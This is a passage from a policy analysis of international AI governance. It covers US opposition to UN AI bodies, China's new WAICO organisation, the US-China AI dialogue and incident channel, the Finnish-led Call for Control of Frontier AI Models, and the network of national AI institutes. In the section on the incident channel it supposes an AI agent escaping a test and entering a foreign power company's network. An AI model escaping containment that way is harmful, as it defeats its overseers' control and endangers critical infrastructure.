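Some partners evidently see no need to choose between Washington and the UN. Costa Rica helped lead the talks that created the UN's panel and dialogue, and El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the Geneva session. Both countries joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before that session opened.

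The American programme deals mainly with access to AI and, through the work on agents, with technical standards. It does not offer other countries a joint assessment of frontier risks or a way to check American developers' promises. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. He meant this as proof of success, but supporters of a UN role could cite it to argue that those people should have a say in how AI is governed.

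### Testing four explanations

Officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones. Four explanations are plausible, and they imply different things about what the United States would oppose and accept.

| Explanation | The US should oppose | The US should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Principled objection to supranational rule | Binding rules from any international body | Voluntary texts, talks and deals between governments |
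| Protection of a technological lead | Limits on American developers, whoever sets them | Rules that spread American technology or restrain rivals |
| General hostility to the UN | UN activities, even those that bind nobody | Similar activities in another forum |
| Pressure from industry | What AI companies oppose | What AI companies ask for |

Much of the record is consistent with a principled objection to supranational rule. The New Delhi and G20 texts that the United States endorsed are voluntary and refer to national sovereignty. The channel for AI incidents that it agreed with China in 2026 is bilateral, with no authority above the two governments. The Action Plan also criticises friendly bodies like the OECD, as one would expect if the United States objected to international rules in general.

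But the United States also voted against the members of a scientific panel that has no power to compel anyone. According to CSIS, the 2025 US order on AI exports is meant to get the world to adopt American "technologies, standards, and governance models". If the US government thinks governance must be local, it should be uneasy about exporting its own. Officials could fairly answer that buyers choose American products freely, but that answer would be less convincing if the State Department sent its draft letter warning partner countries against rival initiatives.

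Trump more clearly expressed the interest of a technologically leading country when he tied his rejection of global regulation directly to the US lead over China. The United States has five times China's computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so under a treaty that capped every country at China's present level, it would lose four-fifths of that capacity and China would lose none.

However, a different treaty, one that froze every country's computing power at today's level, could suit the United States because it would preserve the country's fivefold advantage. The founders of the nuclear inspection system made a similar bargain, and a government that cared only about its lead might at least explore one for AI. The administration has not done so at the UN. Its public statements do not make clear whether it expects the lead to grow, doubts that anyone could verify a Chinese freeze,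 or does not want American companies to stop growing.

The US interest in protecting its lead in AI also fails to explain why its position changed in 2025. The country was already ahead in 2024, when it sponsored a UN resolution and agreed to the Global Digital Compact, which promised the panel and the dialogue. The Biden administration protected the lead in other ways. It restricted chip exports and, in Kratsios's account, adopted a framework that put countries such as India in a second tier of buyers. Both the Biden and Trump administrations protected the lead, and neither offered the UN any control over American developers. The US attitude to discussing risk and sharing evidence changed in 2025, although these activities required little of the country.

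Hostility to the UN explains that change better. The vote against the panel fits a wider pattern that includes unpaid dues and the order to withdraw from 31 UN entities. But hostility to the UN cannot explain why the United States asked the G20, which is not a UN body, not to create new institutions for AI. It also doesn't easily explain why the administration sent an adviser to Geneva, where, according to Brookings, she spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The administration seems willing to attend UN meetings as long as they remain discussions.

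Industry pressure is the hardest of the four to judge, because the companies disagree and much lobbying is private. At the launch of the dialogue in September 2025, Meta encouraged other countries to follow the Action Plan, while Microsoft talked about closing the gap between countries with AI and those without it. A year later, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for more than the US government would accept. Altman said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" and that democratic control would require international cooperation, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Amodei wanted common standards for testing and a way to verify what models can do.

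These requests do not prove that the companies would welcome binding rules. Altman and Amodei had called on developers to slow the pace of frontier AI, but ABC News noted that both their companies released new models within about a week. A chief executive can also publicly ask for global rules knowing that Washington will block them. Still, the embargo on Anthropic's models shows that the administration does not simply do what a leading developer wants. Industry influence is more plausible in the export programme, which helps American suppliers of chips, cloud services and models find foreign customers.

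The United States probably rejects binding limits on AI mainly to protect its lead. That motive alone does not explain its opposition to a panel of unpaid scientists, which also reflects the administration's distrust of the UN and dislike of the safety agenda. The weight of each motive can only be inferred, because votes and speeches do not show what officials said to one another beforehand.

### Why leading states avoid universal bodies

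A powerful state has reasons to avoid universal bodies that have little to do with Trump or AI. Political scientists use the term "forum shopping" for choosing the international body in which one's own position is most likely to prevail. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner argued that the great powers largely decide whether the world gets effective rules, and that they pick the forum to suit the outcome they want:

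- If the great powers agree with one another and with most other states, they can write common rules and use a universal body to make them legitimate.
- If they agree with one another but not with most other states, they write the rules in a small club, such as the OECD.
- If they disagree with one another but other states are open to persuasion, each recruits followers for its own standard.
- If they disagree with one another and with most other states, universal bodies produce "sham standards", which governments sign and nobody enforces.

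In the 1980s the United States was unhappy with the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency in which developing countries had a majority. It took intellectual property to the world trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return for concessions, and got a binding agreement in 1994. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in 2007 that powerful states also like to split a subject into many narrow agreements, because this makes it harder for weaker states to bargain as a bloc.

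The American approach to AI fits this theory in several respects. Through Pax Silica, the United States chooses its partners and deals with them on supply chains, where it has a lot to offer. The new development fund is at the World Bank, which formally belongs to the UN system but whose members vote according to their shareholdings. The United States has the largest share, at about 16%, whereas in the General Assembly it has one vote in 193.

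Russia also prefers some forums to others. At the Security Council in September 2025, its representative objected to discussing AI there, on the grounds that Western states are overrepresented, but supported a coordinating role for the UN as a whole.

The theory fits less well with the Trump administration's criticism of the OECD and the G7 in its Action Plan. A government that only wanted a favourable forum would probably try to write AI rules in those bodies, where the United States has great influence and China is not a member.

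The United States may prefer to set standards through the market. The official *AI Action Plan* page states that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". If most foreign ministries, banks and hospitals run on American systems, American companies' design choices become the norm without governments having to negotiate them. This works only as long as customers keep buying, and governments that fear another shutdown, or can get a good Chinese model for free, may look for alternatives.

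Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may show more clearly why the United States rejects global governance of AI. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council in September that Britain would put the control of AI at the centre of its presidency and seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is separate from the UN, and its host that year will be a close American ally. If the United States accepts common safety tests there, that would suggest that distrust of the UN is a large part of its objection. If it refuses even voluntary tests, the more likely reasons are a wish to protect its lead in AI or a dislike of the safety agenda.

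## Why China supports the UN and is also building its own organisation

At the Security Council meeting in September 2026 where Michael Kratsios warned against a drift towards global governance, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI worldwide, according to the state news agency Xinhua's summary of his speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Ten weeks earlier, China had founded its own AI organisation in Shanghai, outside the UN. Chinese officials see no conflict between the two policies. One reason may be that, in its main policy texts, China has not asked the UN for anything that would let outsiders examine a Chinese AI system.

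### What China asks of the UN

Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2025) summarised it as governance that all countries discuss and promote, and whose benefits they all share. In the initiative itself, China supported talks within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI, called for tests that match an AI system's level of risk, and opposed exclusive groups and barriers to technology.

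China's July 2025 action plan, reproduced in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good" and backs the UN panel and dialogue that the General Assembly created a month later. At the dialogue's launch, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called the founding resolution a "significant step forward" (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025).

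| Text | What China asks of the UN | Limits on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Host talks on an international AI institution | Prudence, especially from major powers |
| Action plan, July 2025 | Serve as the main channel; set up the panel and the dialogue | None |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | Play an "important role" | None |
| Fu's statement to the Security Council, September 2026 | Serve as the main channel; give developing countries more say | Caution, no arms race, and final decisions by humans |

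None of the first three texts proposes outside inspection of AI developers, and neither does Xinhua's summary of the fourth. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) did call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and spoke of measures to "forestall loss of control", but he did not say who would check that a country had them. One Chinese proposal comes closer to shared testing. Brookings reports that in July 2026 a government research academy called on organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. Taking part would be voluntary, and developers could still keep their unreleased models to themselves.

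Other leaders asked the UN for more that September. Guterres wanted a risk management framework "backed by independent oversight", according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the president of Türkiye, urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. According to Xinhua's summary, Fu spoke a day later and called for a "global governance framework" based on broad consensus, but not for a convention or independent oversight.

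The military language is also undemanding, since a government could accept everything in the table's last column without giving up any weapons. Fu opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, which the laws of war already forbid. Three months earlier, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, had called military AI an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

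While celebrating China's new organisation in Shanghai, Xi referred to the UN's "important role", a weaker phrase than "main channel". He may have been speaking more generally. Two weeks later in New York, Fu called the UN both "the main channel and the main platform", according to China Daily (2026), so the Shanghai speech probably did not mark a change of policy.

### The organisation in Shanghai

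Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The official reason, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), was to answer developing countries' call for help in closing the gap in digital technology. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present.

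Under the agreement, WAICO is an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its seat in Shanghai, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). A UN specialised agency such as the ITU also has its own members and budget, but a formal agreement ties it to the UN. The ministry mentions no such agreement for WAICO. China supported talks on an institution within the UN framework in 2023, so it has either changed its mind or decided not to wait.

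The first signatories included Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia, Laos and Pakistan also signed. Russia and five other former Soviet republics did too, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, which brings together the region's communications authorities. Eight more countries, including Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, had signed by the end of the month, according to Fudan University.

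Joining WAICO does not mean siding with China against the United States. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain alliance, about three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, then went to Shanghai and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

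Fu told diplomats in New York that WAICO would "complement and reinforce" the UN's work through four tasks: building countries' capacity to use AI, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and practical applications. The RCC adds harmonising technical standards, making AI systems compatible with one another, and supporting open-source software. These tasks overlap with the UN's existing work and do not include inspecting AI developers or warning governments during an incident.

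WAICO could therefore help the UN or hinder it. If it pays for computers and engineers in countries that lack them, it will do work that the UN cannot afford. If it writes technical standards that differ from the ITU's, a health ministry in Tanzania may have to choose between the two, or buy from a supplier that uses the same standard as the ministry's existing equipment.

WAICO's voting rules could make a large difference, but China does not seem to have published the text of the agreement, and the official accounts don't cover votes or contributions. One precedent is the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in 2016. China holds slightly more than a quarter of the votes, and the bank's most important decisions need three-quarters, so China can block them. Yet the bank has often financed projects together with the World Bank, which many people had expected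 it to undermine. WAICO could likewise cooperate with the UN and still give China a veto that it lacks in the General Assembly.

Outside observers have mostly emphasised the rivalry. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance "outside the United Nations system". Brookings sees an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure. WAICO is legally outside the UN, but so are the OECD and the Council of Europe, and few people regard their work on AI as an attack on the UN.

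UN officials have been polite about the new organisation. In Shanghai, Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. At Fu's briefing in New York, Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, welcomed the conference's attention to capacity-building but added that the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance". He probably made that point because some people doubt it.

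### What China gains

China's wish for support among developing countries explains both policies well. Besides the 5,000 training places, Xi promised joint AI centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and access for 30 countries to an AI weather-warning system. At the UN, China has gathered interested states in a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building. Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, told the group that AI was very important to the UN's 2030 development agenda.

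These offers meet a real need. China Daily reports that a Zambian diplomat at Fu's briefing said most African countries were held back more by a lack of computing power than of talent, and that the promises made in Shanghai were "of real consequence". Pakistan's ambassador wanted the data, models and computing capacity to develop AI at home, not just finished products. Each of these governments has one vote in the General Assembly, where China also wants support on matters such as Taiwan and human rights. Praising the UN pleases them and requires no concession from China. WAICO also lets China avoid sharing credit with other donors, as it would have to if it paid the same money into Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI.

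American export controls are another likely motive. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2024, Fu told the Security Council that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences", according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). In 2026 he objected to exclusive "small circles" in technology and to forcing countries to choose sides. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* links WAICO's creation to tighter American controls on chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

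But neither the UN nor WAICO can make American companies sell chips to China. At most, they could make US export controls look illegitimate and help Chinese companies find customers elsewhere. WAICO's work on open-source software and compatible systems fits the second aim, since many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese. China's opposition to the controls therefore explains its choice of words and some of WAICO's tasks better than it explains China's support for the UN's panel and dialogue.

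Chinese leaders may also sincerely believe that the UN should have a large role in governing AI. They have supported one since at least 2023, and the UN's respect for national sovereignty suits a government that dislikes foreign criticism of its internal affairs. But this support also serves China's interests, because no UN body can bind China against its will. Judging whether the leaders are sincere requires looking at cases where supporting the UN might work against those interests.

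### Cases where support could be costly

By 22 September 2026, 21 countries had joined a call for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems. Neither China nor the United States was among them, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). China's absence is weak evidence about its attitude to the UN, because the organisers may not have asked it to join, and Chinese officials may have seen the group as another small circle. Chinese officials also have a strategic reason to be wary of any slowdown, since it could preserve the American lead.

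Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, took a position between joining and staying silent. Jahangir and Hendrix report that it backed calls to pace frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", a warning China could also have given.

Autonomous weapons are a better test, because the UN has discussed limits on them for years and China has a large army. In 2018 China announced that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them very narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped once running and could expand their own abilities by learning. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China little. The definition was still in dispute in 2025, when it was one of the two themes that received particular attention in the Geneva talks, according to SIPRI, a peace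 research institute in Stockholm.

In November 2023, a committee of the General Assembly passed the UN's first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, with China among the 8 abstentions. Its main request was that the Secretary-General collect governments' views and write a report. China has endorsed many UN texts on civilian AI that were no more demanding, so it probably abstained because the subject was military.

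Declarations from meetings that China hosts do not always mention the UN. In September 2025 China hosted the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes Russia, India, Iran and Pakistan but not the United States. The members issued a statement on AI that supported the UN's "core role", according to GMT8 Press (2025). Fourteen months later, China hosted the summit of APEC, which includes the United States. The declaration from that summit does not mention the UN.

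The contrast between the two texts suggests that China names the UN when its guests agree and does not insist when one of them would probably object. If China thought the UN's role in AI governance was vital, it might have been willing to argue over it in Shenzhen. But two texts are limited evidence, and the earlier one dealt only with AI, while APEC's leaders discussed the whole economy.

None of these cases shows how China would respond to a serious proposal for inspections, because nobody has offered it specific terms. Its record in other fields is mixed. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, China resisted international checks on its emissions. But it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and lets foreign inspectors into its chemical plants. The convention also binds the United States and Russia, and chemical weapons mattered much less to China's security or economy than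 AI does now. China might accept inspectors again if American laboratories had to admit them too, although it would be giving up far more secrecy than it did in 1997.

Together, the cases suggest that China praises the UN more because it gives up little by doing so and wants developing countries' support than out of strong conviction. They do not rule out conviction, since governments often hold a principle sincerely but make exceptions for their armies.

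### Russia and India

Russia also signed the WAICO agreement and has said more openly what kind of UN process it wants. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September that each state should decide for itself how humans keep control of AI. He added that international dialogue had to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus.

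Consensus would give Russia a veto over any result, and a strictly intergovernmental dialogue would leave companies and campaigners with little influence. Russia did not insist on consensus in 2019, when it had the votes to start negotiations on its cybercrime treaty over Western objections. Its support for the UN seems to depend on whether the procedure gives it control. Russia has few frontier developers, so it has less to protect than China and more reason to make sure others cannot write the rules without it.

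India shows that a government can champion developing countries without always promoting the UN. India, a member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, had repeatedly endorsed a UN role in AI before its own summit. It joined the Paris statement in February 2025. That July, it also joined a statement by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. Yet the declaration India negotiated as host in February 2026 leaves out the UN panel and dialogue.

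In CircleID, James Görgen complains that the New Delhi declaration does not mention developing countries or the transfer of technology to them either. He adds that by joining Pax Silica that week, India stood to gain American diplomats' help in buying advanced chips, which the State Department has advertised to partner countries as a "concierge service".

Indian officials could defend their choice on the merits. The declaration's sections on computing resources and skills address what many poorer countries want most, and the United States signed it. If officials had to choose, an American signature may have seemed more useful to a country without data centres than a paragraph on the UN panel. But the declaration doesn't oblige the United States to provide anything, which weakens this defence.

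India is also cautious about UN limits on its own forces. Like Russia, it voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. It prefers to discuss these weapons in the separate Geneva talks, where it can block a decision.

### Two kinds of resistance

The claim that great powers resist the UN combines refusing to endorse its work on AI with refusing to give it authority. The United States now does both. China endorses the UN's work at almost every opportunity, but has not offered the UN any authority over Chinese developers or weapons.

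In 2024 the United States and China both endorsed the UN's work on AI, but neither offered the UN authority over its own companies. Since then, only the American position on endorsement has changed much. A new American president could therefore restore friendly relations with the UN's AI bodies without making inspections any more likely.

China's endorsement still has some practical value because it will make the UN dialogue harder to end after its second session. If the United States stays away, China will also have more influence over what the dialogue discusses, and it has strong reasons to steer discussion towards training and access instead of the supervision of frontier models.

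But China made its working arrangement for AI incidents directly with the United States, the country whose AI systems could do it the most harm, rather than through the UN or WAICO. The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal "narrow".

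## Agreements among a few states, and whether they replace the UN

The deal between the United States and China is the best example for people who think AI governance can do without the UN. They argue that a few states hold nearly all frontier capability, so an agreement among those states would control nearly all of the danger. They also argue that a handful of governments can agree sooner than the UN's 193 members. The UN could still publish reports and hold meetings, but those few states would make the important rules.

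The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so rules in those two countries could remove most of the danger. But that does not mean they will agree on anything substantial, or that other countries will stay behind and accept what the two decide.

### What the United States and China agreed in September 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and no second meeting followed. The two countries later returned to the subject in trade talks. On 24 September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that their economic teams had held a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round. Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit at the time, and both governments published an agreement as the visit ended.

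*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions side by side:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
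| Incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel | The same |

The American and Chinese texts are identical in substance. The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI". Beijing may not have agreed to the term, or it may have agreed but chosen not to use it.

Much less is known about how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, still found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

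玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short and both sides had left the specifics for November. Those specifics make up most of what an incident agreement would normally contain. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the two governments still had to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do if one side failed to report.

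The channel still has one clear use. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an American company's AI agent escaped a test and got into a Chinese power company's network, China might mistake it for an attack, so Washington would have a strong motive to tell Beijing what had happened. It would have much less reason to disclose an escape that China had not noticed.

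### What came of the November round

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department in charge. A month later Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

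The two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, which may count as the November exchange. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published any terms for the incident channel by early December.

Accounts of what the leaders agreed also differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", a phrase that Xinhua's article does not use.

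The next day, Bessent went further and described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Xinhua did not mention this agreement. It is plausible, since Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But "major" is vague enough that a commander could argue it excludes a single drone strike.

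The rivalry continued that week. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, had told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

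The dialogue also depends on the trade talks that produced it. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could end too, because no treaty or secretariat exists to keep them going. A UN meeting held under a General Assembly resolution is harder to cancel over a tariff dispute.

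Two governments can reach an agreement quickly, but this one was quick partly because it left out the difficult parts. Other great-power texts have the same weakness. Also on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said it would not force countries to comply.

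China does not present its dialogue with the United States as a substitute for the UN. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

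A month later Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed something closer to joint leadership by two countries. He said China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Wang may have meant that the two would prepare proposals for everyone else to consider. But in November, when a reporter asked about an American supply-chain agreement with nine other countries, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", an objection it apparently doesn't apply to a group of two that includes China.

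### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The leaders of Finland and Norway started a different kind of small group that September. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney to recruit him, and Carney replied "Of course. We're in" within ten minutes.

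*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) had 22 signatories at its launch on 21 September. They were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, plus the president of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan were not among them. France's absence is surprising, because it called the Security Council meeting on frontier AI two days later.

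The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
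- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

The last request goes well beyond the High-level Advisory Body's position in 2024, when it did not think the case for an enforcement agency had been made. But "explore" commits nobody to creating an institution, and UN members could set one up inside the UN, alongside it (like the IAEA), or entirely outside it.

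Governments tend to meet after a disaster or when a host chooses to invite them. Thresholds could solve this problem by having a test result trigger the meeting, for instance when a model first broke into a well-defended network without help. But someone would have to run the test, and companies would have to hand over the model. Governments would also have to agree on the threshold in advance, and the United States and China have not yet published even a definition of a serious incident.

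The first request is odd because only governments, not companies, can make tests mandatory. The signatories could do so at home and bar untested models from their markets. Anthony Aguirre, head of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, wanted them to do this. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the mood at the UN but said the situation required "practical solutions", including licensing, legal liability and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets.

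The Call contains no such threat, and carrying one out would hurt the signatories. A ban on American models would leave most of them with Chinese models or much weaker alternatives. But their combined market is large, and American companies would not want to lose it.

A more modest follow-up came within seven weeks. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), citing Agence France-Presse, reports that on 9 November governments, researchers and leading AI companies jointly pledged, in a declaration named after Paris, to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something goes seriously wrong.

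The Call is some evidence against the view that small groups make the UN unnecessary. Its sponsors formed a small group because that was fast, then used the group to ask all UN members to consider a new institution.

### The network of national AI institutes

Specialists in several governments have been working on common tests for AI since 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of the Seoul summit, first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China.

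The institutes have run joint exercises in which several teams test the same model. The method matters more than the score, because two laboratories can get different results from one model if they word the questions differently or give it different tools. Any capability threshold would depend on this work, because if two countries' testers disagree about whether a model has crossed it, diplomats will argue about the test instead of the danger the model poses.

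The network has survived the change in American policy, with some alterations. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it, among other things, to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025 the members, still including the United States, dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

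Testing frontier models is the best case for keeping some work in a small group. Only a few governments employ people who can do it, and including all 193 UN member states would not improve the tests. However, the institutes have no power to stop a release, and they often depend on companies for access. Most governments were also not members, and Kenya was the only one from Africa, so most would have to trust the results without taking part in the tests.

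### What governments outside these groups want

In September 2026, Jahangir and Hendrix collected what governments outside the Western AI powers and China said about AI during the General Assembly's opening weeks. Their selection isn't a survey, but the range is wide:

| What they emphasised | Examples |
|---|---|
| Rules open to all | Türkiye wanted a UN convention. Barbados called for "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa demanded an African stake in writing them. |
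| Access to the technology | DR Congo backed the UN dialogue and a capacity-building fund. Bangladesh asked for skills and affordable technology. South Korea proposed a global AI hub. |
| National freedom | India defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem. Argentina promised not to regulate pre-emptively. |
| Less alarm about risk | Nigeria refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia". |
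| An existing small group | Japan pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a code of conduct that began in the G7. |

Pakistan has warned that pacing AI "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", which points to a weakness of an agreement between only the leading AI countries. If the United States and China agreed to slow down and to keep their most dangerous models from everyone else, they might do so purely for safety, but to Pakistan it would look like two companies agreeing to divide a market. Pakistan could not easily tell the difference, because it would have no seat at the talks and no way to inspect the models.

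Some of these statements are also bad news for supporters of the UN. A universal negotiation would include Nigeria, which is impatient with talk of danger, and Argentina, which objects to rules, as well as Türkiye, which wants a convention. Many governments would probably ask for technology in return for their agreement, and the talks would be long.

Türkiye and South Africa also signed the Call, so they evidently see no contradiction between joining a small group and wanting universal rules. Kazakhstan signed it too, after joining both the American-led Pax Silica and China's WAICO. DR Congo and South Africa mentioned their minerals, which give them some bargaining power, though less than a country with chip factories has.

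### Where a few states are enough

A limit on how two rivals use AI against each other requires only their agreement. If the United States and China want to keep humans in charge of major military operations, they don't need Norway's consent. The Cold War treaties on long-range missiles worked this way. They bound Washington and Moscow, lasted as long as both wanted them, and never included China. The last treaty of this kind expired in February 2026.

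Small groups also seem better suited to handling incidents, because warnings have to be quick. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals, and it was working by the end of August.

A universal body can be nearly as fast as a small group when the great powers want it to be. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. By September, governments had adopted a convention through the IAEA that requires states to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other states. It entered into force in October, six months after the accident, which is faster than most small groups manage. The difference between this and the UN's 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons has more to do with what the strongest states wanted than with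 how many states took part.

A few states cannot make others accept their terms as fair. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points of a deal among themselves. Several other governments were furious, and the full conference only "took note" of the deal. A year later in Cancún, after all the governments had been able to negotiate, the conference made most of the same terms official.

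Later entrants are a bigger problem for AI. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere in under two weeks in July 1963. France and China refused to join, and China exploded its first bomb the following year. A deal among the leading states can even encourage newcomers, if other states conclude that they must build the technology themselves to get a say.

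Some researchers recommend that small groups of countries develop AI together. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, argues that countries without frontier AI can either depend on foreign systems, which their owners might withhold, or limit their use of AI and fall behind. It proposes that mid-sized "bridge powers" instead pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025), from Oxford University, describes how such a group might reach the frontier by sharing the early stages of training and focusing on areas where scale matters less.

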